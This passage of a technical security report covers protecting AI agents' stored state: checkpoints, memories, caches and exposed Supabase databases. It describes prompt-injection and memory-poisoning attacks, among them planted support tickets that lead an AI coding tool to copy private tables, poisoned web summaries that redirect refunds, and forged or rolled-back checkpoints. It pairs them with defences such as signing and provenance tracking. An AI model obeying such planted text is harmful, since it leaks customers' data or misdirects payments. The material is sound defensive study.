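The shop could use the same method for checkpoints if it moved them to PostgreSQL, but this would take more work. LangGraph's tables have a column for the thread but none for the customer, so the shop would need another table that links the two. It also couldn't make the `checkpoints` table append-only just by withdrawing permission to change rows, because LangGraph's command for saving a checkpoint updates the row if it already exists. Neither PostgreSQL nor Redis can check a refund amount inside a checkpoint, because both store the checkpoint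 as a string of bytes.

### How far does Valkey trust a logged-in client?

In September 2026, Olson and colleagues explained which bugs Valkey's developers now treat as vulnerabilities. The developers used to publish an advisory for almost any bug that let one client affect another's data or service. If a bug requires a login and only interrupts the service, they now fix it in an ordinary release without an advisory.

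| Bug | Does Valkey publish an advisory? |
|---|---|
| A client crashes the server without logging in | Yes |
| A logged-in client reads memory that may hold another client's data | Yes |
| A logged-in client might be able to run code on the server | Yes |
| A client does something its ACL doesn't allow | Yes |
| A client with permission to run scripts crashes or freezes the server | No |

They reason that a client that can run commands can usually do plenty of damage already, such as deleting data or filling the memory. A client with permission to run scripts can already freeze the server with an endless loop, so a bug that freezes the server gives it no new power.

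Valkey still treats an ACL as a barrier around data, but operators shouldn't rely on a login requirement to protect the service from users who have accounts. Suppose the kitchen shop gives a supplier's tool server an account that can read only the list of opening hours. Valkey will publish an advisory if a bug lets the supplier read customers' conversations. The fix for a bug that lets the supplier crash the server may appear only in the release notes, even though the shop could lose every conversation saved since the last snapshot. An operator who installs only the updates that come with an advisory would then miss that fix.

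Like the Valkey project, PostgreSQL's security team generally treats a crash caused by a logged-in user's valid query as an ordinary bug. The policy matters more for a state store because operators are more likely to give every worker, script and tool the same powerful login.

### Are primary databases safer in practice?

Primary databases have had the same problem with defaults. MongoDB, which many companies use as their primary database, didn't require a login by default, and according to Orca, tens of thousands of MongoDB servers were open to the internet in 2017. Attackers emptied many of them and left ransom notes. Later that year, MongoDB 3.6 made new installations listen only for local connections but still didn't require a login. Like Redis's supplied configuration, this default protects the data only until the operator opens the server to the network.

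Elasticsearch, a database for searching text and logs, went further. Its developers charged for the login feature until 2019, then turned on both logins and encryption by default in version 8.0, released in 2022. Orca expects vector databases to go through the same cycle.

#### Lovable and Supabase

The best recent evidence on primary databases comes from Supabase, a hosting service built on PostgreSQL. In a typical Supabase application, the visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that Supabase intends to be public and that anyone can find in the page's code. Row-level security is supposed to determine what each visitor may read, but PostgreSQL leaves it off for new tables.

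Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language descriptions, often uses Supabase for storage. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a study by the German security company Crissy Field, which found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to the browser before anyone had logged in.

That number doesn't measure leaks, because some records, such as a shop's product list or a public blog, are meant to be public. Crissy Field also found email addresses in the records of 7,403 sites, but some were public contact addresses or test data. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that an automatic classifier flagged roughly 4,000 applications as exposing sensitive data. Ganglani gives this as 15.9% of all Lovable applications that used Supabase, but the percentage fits only those that sent records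 without a login. The share of all 34,545 would be about 12%.

Among the clear cases, one forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and over 200,000 chat messages, and other applications exposed passport numbers, contracts and payment data. KIberblick notes that the sample doesn't represent all Lovable applications and that Crissy Field sells security reviews. The study also left out Lovable's own database service.

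UpGuard's September 2026 survey extended beyond Lovable. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* that UpGuard collected about 300,000 web domains that appeared to use Supabase and tested whether a stranger could read a table called `users`. If no such table existed, the error message sometimes suggested another one. UpGuard found 16,326 databases with readable tables, or about 5% of the domains. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* reports that 9,104 of these databases contained personal data.

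The true number of open databases could be higher, since a database with a protected `users` table might have an open table under another name. On the other hand, UpGuard mostly judged the contents by the names of tables and fields, without reading the records. It looked more closely at a few. One, from a service for creators of adult content, held details of 65,467 users and more than 100,000 private messages. Another, from a service that helps people move to Canada, held 884 passwords in plain text.

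#### Whose job is it to turn the rules on?

Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a public vulnerability record, attributes weak row-level security in Lovable-generated sites to Lovable and gives the flaw a severity of 9.3. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. But many of its customers chose Lovable because they don't write software, and an application without row-level security looks normal to the person testing it, so the customer would have to know that the setting exists.

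Supabase has since enabled row-level security by default for tables created through its control panel, which also warns about unprotected tables. Antipov adds that new tables no longer become available to browsers automatically. This change began with new projects in May 2026 and was due to reach existing projects on 30 October. Tables that already existed keep their old permissions, so the applications in these surveys stay open until their owners secure them.

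Database rules also can't protect data if an employee makes an internal tool public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable and similar services, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data.

The surveys show that a database's configuration matters more than the choice of product, and that a finer-grained control can give people false confidence when it is turned off. But none of this shows that primary databases in general are as exposed as Redis servers. The kitchen shop's customers never connect to PostgreSQL directly, so a missing row rule there wouldn't open the database to the internet.

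#### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. Its founder said that an AI had written all the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers found the public Supabase key within minutes of opening the site. Row-level security was missing, so the key gave them full access to the database.

Anyone could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys. An attacker with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent.

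Wiz could also change any post. It reported the problem late on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the most sensitive tables within an hour and a half. The first two fixes mostly stopped people from reading private data, but Wiz could still edit a live post after both. Moltbook needed two more rounds of fixes to block edits and close some tables that Wiz had found in the meantime. The repair took about three hours.

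Moltbook's primary database had the same effect as a writable state store for the agents that read the site. A stranger who could edit posts on an ordinary forum might spread lies or deface it. Moltbook's readers included thousands of agents that might also have followed instructions in an edited post, using whatever tools their owners had given them.

### Rules don't travel with copied data

Suppose the kitchen shop uses row-level security to let each support employee see only the orders from their own region. The agent serves every region, so its account can read all orders, and the agent saves the kettle order in a checkpoint. If the shop then gives its staff a page for reading past conversations, and it uses the worker's Redis login, an employee in the north can read a southern customer's address. PostgreSQL enforced its rule correctly, but only on the `orders` table, not on copies of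 its contents.

Permissions can also change after the agent has made the copy. If the shop withdraws an employee's access to a confidential document, the agent can stop fetching passages from it, but the passages it already fetched are still in that employee's old sessions.

It's also harder to find out what a state store contains. A customer table has an `address` column, which a company can hide from certain accounts or mark as personal data. In a LangGraph checkpoint, the same address is part of a long message list stored as bytes. UpGuard could estimate from field names alone how many Supabase databases held personal data. The same method would find almost nothing in LangGraph's `checkpoint_blobs` table, whose columns have names like `channel`, `version` and `blob`.

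Developers may also think of Redis as a cache and leave it out of the company's list of systems that hold personal data. There are no good figures on how often this happens. The kitchen shop could easily make this mistake if it had used Redis only for rate limits before adding the agent.

### Retention and deletion duties

Data-protection law covers caches as well as primary databases. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a company may keep personal data only for as long as a stated purpose requires. People can often require the company to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. If the data leaks, the company may have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, as KIberblick points out to owners of open Lovable applications.

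Tax law usually requires businesses to keep financial records for several years, so the shop may have good reason to keep its record of the refund. That hardly justifies keeping the customer's address in six checkpoints and a pending write. The shop therefore needs separate retention periods for the primary database and the agent's state.

If the customer asks the shop to erase everything it can, deleting one row in PostgreSQL could also remove the orders and messages that refer to it. The agent's records have no such links. Someone would have to find:

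- every thread the customer ever started, with its checkpoints, pending writes and event log;
- the memory about the cracked kettle, and its embedding;
- any cached answer that mentions the order, which may have no customer ID attached;
- the rate-limit counter with the customer's email address in its name.

The shop can make this manageable by recording each thread and memory ID beside the customer's row when the agent creates it. Expiry times also help, and Redis handles them better because PostgreSQL needs a scheduled job to delete old rows. With either database, an operator who restores a backup has to repeat any deletions made since the backup was made, or the erased customer's data will reappear.

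The 72-hour limit is hard to meet without good records. The report to the regulator should include the approximate number of people affected and the kinds of data leaked, if the company can establish them. The kitchen shop would have to decode its checkpoints to find out, and it couldn't learn from Redis which ones the intruder had read.

### Is a state store just another database?

Orca advises companies to protect a vector database as they would PostgreSQL or MySQL, with authentication, encryption, network isolation, access logging and regular reviews. It also recommends checking data before it goes into the database and removing passwords and personal details. Orca attributes the problem to the industry's slowness to adopt such protections rather than a fundamental flaw in the technology, and argues that companies that do all this can eliminate it entirely.

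This is good advice against the attackers Orca studied, who find an open database and read it. A required login or a working row rule would have kept strangers out of nearly all the exposed servers described so far, from Redis to Supabase. An operator who skips these steps would gain little from more sophisticated protections.

Xie and colleagues argue that access control isn't enough. In the attacks they tested, the agent itself saved the planted text, so strong passwords, careful ACLs and row-level security would not have blocked it.

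Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority that stored text can have. It has "exposure authority" if the agent loads it into the model's context, and "execution authority" to the extent that it changes what the agent does. A sentence in a file that the agent loads every time has more exposure authority than the same sentence in a searchable memory, even if the same person wrote both. Database permissions don't capture this difference. They therefore want separate rules for what may enter lasting state, when it may return to the context, and how much it may influence the agent. Xie and colleagues call this state-centric security and describe its aims, but they don't build or test such a system.

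Someone who shares Orca's view could reply that ordinary databases have always held dangerous text. Xie and colleagues model their attack on stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker posts a comment containing code that later runs in other visitors' browsers. Access control in the database doesn't stop that attack either, since anyone may post a comment. Web developers prevent it by having the program that displays the comment encode the text, so the browser shows the code instead of running it.

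The comparison is fair about where the fault lies, but agents can't use the same remedy. A browser follows strict rules about which characters start a piece of code, whereas a language model has no such rules, and no known way of marking text guarantees that a model will treat it only as information. Until one exists, the usual database controls will protect agents less completely than they protect a well-written website.

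Primary databases can also lack effective access control when an agent queries them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discusses a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which a developer asks the AI coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the application's primary database through an account called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. Customers write the tickets, so an attacker could submit one with instructions to copy private data from other tables to a place the attacker can read.

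Xie and colleagues' definition of persistent state covers this case because it includes any database that an agent's tools use. Orca's advice also helps here. If Cursor had used an account that could read only the tickets table, the model might still have followed the attacker's instructions, but PostgreSQL would have denied access to the other tables.

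## What still protects the agent once someone can reach the store?

Suppose an attacker can connect to the kitchen shop's Redis server and has a working password. The shop now has to rely on the form in which it saved the records, the checks its workers make when loading them, and the services the agent calls. How much these help depends on what the attacker can do:

- A reader can copy the store but not change it, for instance by stealing a backup.
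- A writer can also add, change and delete records.
- A fellow tenant has an ordinary account with the same agent and no database login.
- An attacker on a compromised worker runs code there and can use its passwords and keys.

The evidence is mostly framework documentation, source code and small laboratory tests. It shows what a measure should stop more clearly than how well the measure works in a real break-in.

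### Encrypting records before they reach the store

Disk encryption helps if someone steals the disk, but a running database returns readable data to anyone who logs in. With application-level encryption, the worker encrypts each record before sending it to Redis, so a reader without the key gets only meaningless bytes.

LangGraph developers can encrypt checkpoints by wrapping the checkpointer's normal serializer in LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer*. The normal serializer turns an object into a type label and bytes, and the wrapper encrypts the bytes. On LangChain's Agent Server, which hosts LangGraph agents, the operator only has to set an AES key. According to LangChain's *Add encryption at rest*, the server then encrypts checkpoint data and any JSON fields the operator lists.

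OpenAI's *EncryptedSession* does the same for sessions in the Agents SDK. It derives a separate key for each session from a master key and the session ID, so a record copied into another session won't decrypt.

#### Where the key has to be

The key must stay out of the store and its backups, but the worker needs it for every record. The simplest place to keep it is in a setting on the worker, but an attacker who runs code there can read it.

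A key management service (KMS) keeps the master key on separate machines and decrypts data on request. An attacker on the worker can still request decryption, but the service logs each request, and the shop can cut off the worker's access.

LangChain also supports a different key for each tenant, which limits the damage if one key leaks. A company can also make a tenant's data unreadable everywhere, including in old backups, by destroying that tenant's key. This doesn't work for a single OpenAI session, because anyone with the master key and the session ID can derive the session's key again.

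Encrypting each tenant's data with a separate key doesn't replace an ownership check. LangChain stores the tenant's name in plain text beside the encrypted record and uses it to choose the key when reading. If a missing check let one tenant open another's thread, the server would probably choose the correct key and decrypt the conversation.

#### What stays readable

LangChain never encrypts thread, run and checkpoint IDs, step numbers, the links between checkpoints, or the ID of the logged-in user. It recommends leaving tenant and owner fields readable too, because authorization rules need them. Field names also stay readable, so a name like `fraud_flag` reveals information even if the field's value is encrypted. Someone reading the shop's store could see who had used the agent and how many steps each conversation took, but couldn't see the kettle customer's address in the checkpoints.

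Encrypting the stored values usually leaves Redis key names and embeddings exposed. Key names can contain personal data, such as the customer's email address in the name of the rate-limit counter. Embeddings stay readable because the database compares them to search memories by similarity, and ordinary encryption would break that search. Someone who can read the embeddings could then try to reconstruct the original text from them, an attack called embedding inversion.

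Encryption makes the agent's records harder to steal but also harder to use, because neither framework can search encrypted text properly. LangChain's custom encryption also adds a risk of data loss. Upgrading to Agent Server 0.6.22 or later corrupts data that versions 0.5.34 to 0.6.21 encrypted with a pre-release version of the feature.

#### Gaps that let forged records through

Authenticated encryption adds a check value, so altered data fails to decrypt. If the worker accepted only records that pass this check, someone with write access but no key couldn't plant a false tool result or a checkpoint that runs code.

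As of January 2026, OpenAI's `EncryptedSession` also accepts unencrypted records. It returns any item that isn't in the encrypted format unchanged, so someone with write access to the store can add a forged message in plain text and the worker will pass it to the model. LangChain's sample code for JSON fields has the same gap. It is there so developers can start encrypting a field without converting old records, but they need to close it afterwards.

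`EncryptedSession` also skips damaged items without an error. A writer who corrupts the saved refund result therefore achieves the same thing as deleting it.

LangChain's encryption example for AWS binds the tenant's name to the encrypted data, so decryption fails if someone changes the name. But its decryption function doesn't check that the name belongs to the tenant it is serving. Someone with write access to the store who copied the whole encrypted value, including the name, into another tenant's record might still get the worker to decrypt it.

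### Signing each checkpoint

The shop can detect forged and moved records by adding a keyed signature to each checkpoint:

tag = HMAC(*k*, tenant, thread, step, content)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key *k* with data to produce a short value called a tag. Without *k*, an attacker can't compute the right tag for new data. The worker saves each checkpoint with its tag. On loading, it recomputes the tag using the tenant and thread it is actually serving, and rejects the checkpoint if the two tags differ. It has to check the tag before deserialization, which could otherwise let malicious bytes run code first.

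The worker must also mark where each field ends. If it simply joined the fields, thread 12 at step 3 and thread 1 at step 23 would both begin with "123".

The kettle session has nine checkpoints, numbered here from 1 to 9. LangGraph's own numbering starts at −1, as LangChain's *Checkpointers* shows. The table shows what happens if someone with write access but no key tampers with the checkpoints.

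| What the writer does | Does the worker accept it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the price in checkpoint 9 from £62 to £190 | No | The tag covers the content |
| Adds a checkpoint 10 with a forged staff approval | No | The writer can't compute a tag |
| Copies in a checkpoint from another customer's thread | No | The tag covers the thread |
| Copies checkpoint 7 over checkpoint 9 | No | The tag covers the step |
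| Deletes checkpoints 8 and 9 and the refund tool's saved output | Yes | Checkpoint 7 is genuine |
| Deletes the whole thread | Yes, as a new conversation | No record is left to check |

#### Restoring an old state

After the writer deletes the last two checkpoints, the worker resumes from before the refund and may send it again. A counter in Redis wouldn't prevent this, because the writer could reset it too. The shop has to keep the counter in a database that the Redis password doesn't give access to, such as PostgreSQL.

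The worker accepts a loaded checkpoint only if its tag is valid and its step number is at least that of the latest step recorded in PostgreSQL. Here the checkpoint is from step 7 and PostgreSQL has recorded step 9, so the worker stops. This check also detects deletion of the whole thread, since PostgreSQL still has a counter for it.

The worker should save the checkpoint first and then raise the counter. If it crashes between the two, the saved step is one ahead of the counter and the session still loads. In the opposite order, a crash would lock the customer out. The counter requires an extra database write at every step, which loses some of the speed Redis was meant to provide. It also blocks legitimate replays unless an operator can reset it. After a replay, a thread may have two genuine versions of step 8, so it is safer to record the latest checkpoint's tag as well as its number.

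*ACRFence* proposes protecting only the actions that can't be undone, such as refunds, by recording their results outside the state that the system restores. If the agent reaches the same refund again after a restore, it either gets the recorded result instead of sending more money or has to continue as a separate branch. This protects the payment but not the rest of the conversation.

Every piece of data in the Hermes attack from *Safe to Resume?* was genuine, and only the combination was dangerous. To catch this, a counter would have to cover the agent's files and its other state together.

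### Tracking where a memory came from

A valid signature doesn't help when the agent itself saves poisoned text. Suppose the agent reads a web page claiming that refunds for cracked kettles must go to a certain payment reference, and it saves a summary of the page as a memory. The worker signs the summary like any other record, and the signature is still valid when the agent retrieves the false instruction weeks later.

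*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents MemLineage, a Python library published in May 2026 that works with LangGraph. It tracks a memory's sources as well as its writer. Each memory has a signature, a trust level and a list of its parents, the earlier records that influenced it. MemLineage also adds each memory to a log designed to make later changes detectable.

The trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside content such as web pages. Level 1 is for text the agent derived from trusted sources and level 2 for text it derived from untrusted ones. A new memory *m* takes the worst level among its important parents:

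trust(*m*) = max trust(*p*), over parents *p* with *w*(*p*, *m*) > *τ*

Here *w* is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how much the parent influenced the new memory, and *τ* is the cutoff. If *w* is above *τ* for every link in a chain of summaries, the last summary is still untrusted, no matter how many times the agent has reworded the original.

In the kettle example, the web page has level 3 and the summary inherits it. When the model later calls `issue_refund` with the payment reference from that summary, MemLineage blocks the call because an important argument came from an untrusted source. It can instead refer the call to a person, remove the suspicious text and try again, or replace the reference with one from a trusted source such as the order record. The agent can still use the memory to answer harmless questions.

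#### Test results

Ouyang and Hou first tested three attacks with scripted agents, so the results were the same every time.

| Defence | Memory signed with an unknown key | Poisoned memory signed with the agent's key | Agent's summary of an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
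| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

This shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would stop attacks on real agents. The tests with real models were small. In a task where the agent summarized an untrusted document and used the summary in a later session, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

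Ouyang and Hou also tested MemLineage on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. The attack succeeded in only one case without a defence, so they made the agent more vulnerable by having it trust instructions in tool results. The attack then succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

Blocking the bad payment didn't always let the agent finish its real task. In the harder test, the agent completed two of the six tasks when MemLineage only refused bad calls, and four when MemLineage could replace the attacker's payment details with correct ones supplied by the benchmark. A real shop would have to identify and label its own trusted sources.

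#### Costs and gaps

MemLineage took about 0.2 milliseconds to save a memory and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight retrieved ones, both negligible compared with a model call. Proving that a record is in the log could be slower in a large store. A proof took 16 microseconds with 16 records and 299 with 256, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. At that rate, one proof in a log of 100,000 records would take more than a tenth of a second.

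MemLineage's estimates of influence are a weaker point. Suppose a language model rates the first link in a chain at 0.9 and each later link 30% lower than the one before, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a cutoff of 0.3, the fifth link doesn't count, and by default MemLineage treats a memory without important parents as trusted. It also treats a memory as trusted if the agent saves it without listing its source. Stricter settings blocked these attacks, but one setting also blocked a legitimate action based on a reminder the user had saved directly.

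MemLineage also treats users' messages as trusted. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but the kitchen shop's users are its customers, and any of them could be an attacker, so the shop would have to label their messages as untrusted. The design also assumes that the attacker can't control the worker or steal its signing keys.

#### AgentKernel's labels

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) proposes labels for secrecy as well as trust. One session might contain a customer's contact preference (trusted and public), their address (trusted and secret), and a supplier's web page (untrusted and public). A single label for the whole session would have to be "untrusted and secret", which would make most of it unusable. AgentKernel works out which parts of the session support each new memory and labels the memory accordingly.

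MemLineage has no secrecy label, so it wouldn't stop the agent from revealing one customer's address to another. AgentKernel's labels are meant to prevent this by controlling who can retrieve each memory. An attacker could still defeat them with text that blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources.

AgentKernel also keeps its signing key outside the agent's code and puts a separate program between the agent and its memory, so someone who took over the agent couldn't copy the key or read the store directly. This works only if the agent has no other route to the store. If the shop's worker kept its Redis password, an attacker who took over the worker could bypass the labels.

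Zou and colleagues report no attack tests and say that measurements under realistic conditions are still to come. There is at least some evidence that MemLineage blocks attacks, while AgentKernel's memory labels are still a proposal.

### Keeping less in the store

An attacker can't steal data that the shop never saved. Removing it beforehand also protects backups and doesn't depend on a key.

#### Removing secrets

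The worker can remove passwords and card numbers from messages and tool results, but it has to do this before saving the first checkpoint, because later edits leave the earlier copies in place. Software that looks for secrets will miss some and remove some harmless text, such as an order number that resembles a card number. The agent also can't use a removed detail later, so a customer may have to repeat it.

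The agent's own credentials never need to be in the conversation. The worker can add the payment service's key when it sends the refund request, after the model has chosen the action.

#### Saving references

The worker could save just "order 4417" instead of the whole order result, and fetch the details again whenever the model needs them. The store would then have seven copies of an order number instead of the customer's address. Someone with write access to the store also couldn't change the price from £62 to £190, because the worker would get it from the primary database.

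Someone with write access to the store could still change the reference so that it points to another customer's order, so the worker has to check who owns the order each time. The worker must also add the order details only to the model's input. If it returns them to the graph's saved state, LangGraph will write them into the next checkpoint.

This requires an extra query whenever the model needs the order, and the agent can't continue if the primary database is down. It also makes past decisions harder to investigate. If the order has changed since the refund, a replay will show the new details instead of the ones the model received.

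#### Short expiry times

If the shop handles 500 conversations a day and keeps each one for 30 days, someone with access to the store can copy 15,000 of them in one visit. If the shop keeps each one for an hour, that person can copy about 21. Expiry helps much less against someone who stays connected and copies each new conversation as it arrives.

`EncryptedSession` ignores items after ten minutes by default. If a customer takes longer than that to reply "yes, go ahead", what they agreed to may no longer be in the agent's context. If the refund result expires and the customer then asks where the money is, the agent may try to issue the refund again. The information needed to complete a refund could also expire while a manager's approval is pending.

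After the ten-minute limit, the library skips old items but leaves them in the underlying store, where someone with the master key could still decrypt them. The shop needs a separate expiry time in Redis or a scheduled job to delete them.

### Recovering after a break-in

The shop should first block the attacker's access, stop the agent from making payments and save a copy of the store as evidence. It can then replace its credentials and decide which records are safe to use.

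#### Replacing credentials

TuxCare's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), a security company's record of one of the LangGraph flaws, includes advice to rotate credentials after suspected unauthorized access to a checkpoint store. Someone with read access may have copied passwords and API keys from conversations, so besides changing the Redis password, the shop has to replace the copied credentials it controls and warn customers about theirs. If someone with write access could have run code on the worker, the shop has to replace every credential the worker could use.

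A stolen encryption key takes more care to replace. LangChain's built-in encryption supports lazy key rotation, and its custom encryption can replace old encrypted data when the server reads it. Records that nobody reads may therefore stay under the stolen key, so the shop should re-encrypt or delete them. Neither step protects copies the attacker already has.

Rotating the master key in a KMS doesn't by itself lock out an attacker who has the worker's login, because the KMS will still decrypt old data for that login. The shop has to cancel the login. If the attacker may also have had the signing key, a valid signature no longer proves that a record saved since the break-in is genuine. Signing those records again with a new key would make any forged ones look genuine.

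#### Finding altered sessions

If the signing key is safe, the shop can check every checkpoint's tag and compare the latest step with the counter in PostgreSQL. Without signatures, it can compare the store with a backup from before the break-in and with its records of orders and refunds. If the payment service has refunded £62 but the session shows no refund, the session needs investigation.

These checks won't find poisoned text that the agent saved in the normal way. An operator who found one poisoned memory could use MemLineage's lists of parents to trace the later memories that came from it. Ouyang and Hou didn't test this use.

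#### Choosing what to discard

The shop doesn't need to treat all its state alike, because some of it is easy to rebuild.

| State | Safest response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic cache and cached tool results | Delete everything | Slower and more expensive answers for a while |
| Tool-server lists | Rebuild from a trusted copy | Setup work |
| List of revoked logins | Cancel all logins | Everyone has to log in again |
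| Pending approvals | Cancel them and ask again | Delayed refunds |
| Sessions with valid tags and counters | Keep them if the worker and signing key were safe | Poisoned text may remain |
| Other sessions | Start again from the order records | Customers may have to repeat themselves |
| Long-term memories | Restore a copy from before the break-in | Loss of newer memories |

*Always-On Agents* warns that restoring old state can repeat payments or bring back old permissions. The shop should therefore compare each restored session with the payment service's records before turning payments back on.

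*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together, which could avoid some mismatches between the two. The system also carries information from failed attempts into the new run. This helps after an ordinary mistake, but after an attack it could bring the poisoned text back.

### Which measures stop which attacker

An attacker who controls a worker can decrypt records, sign false ones and skip the worker's checks, so the most useful limits are in other systems. For example, the payment service could refuse to refund an order twice, to pay anyone but the original customer, or to refund more than £200 without an approval signed with a key that the worker doesn't have.

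| Measure | Reader | Writer | Fellow tenant | Compromised worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption by the worker | Hides contents, but not IDs, key names or searchable embeddings | Blocks forged records if the worker rejects unencrypted ones | No help if the application opens the wrong session | No help |
| Signed checkpoints | No help | Blocks changed, forged and moved records | No help | No help |
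| Signed checkpoints with an outside counter | No help | Also blocks a return to an old state | No help | No help |
| MemLineage | No help | Blocks memories without a valid signature | Can block actions based on planted text if customers' messages count as untrusted | No help |
| Removing secrets and saving references | Leaves less to steal | References prevent changes to saved order details | Leaves less to leak | Leaves less in the store, but the worker can still query the primary database |
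| Short expiry | Limits what one visit reveals | Removes planted records sooner | Leaves less to leak | Little help while the attacker stays |
| ACLs and row-level security | Limit what a stolen login can read | Limit what it can change | Row-level security can keep customers apart | Limit the attacker to the worker's permissions |
| Type allow-list | No help | Blocks records that would run code | No help | No help |
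| Separate caches or LaCache | No help | Little help | Stop most planted answers | No help |
| Limits in the payment service | No help | Block repeated and misdirected refunds | Block repeated and misdirected refunds | Still work, because the worker doesn't control them |
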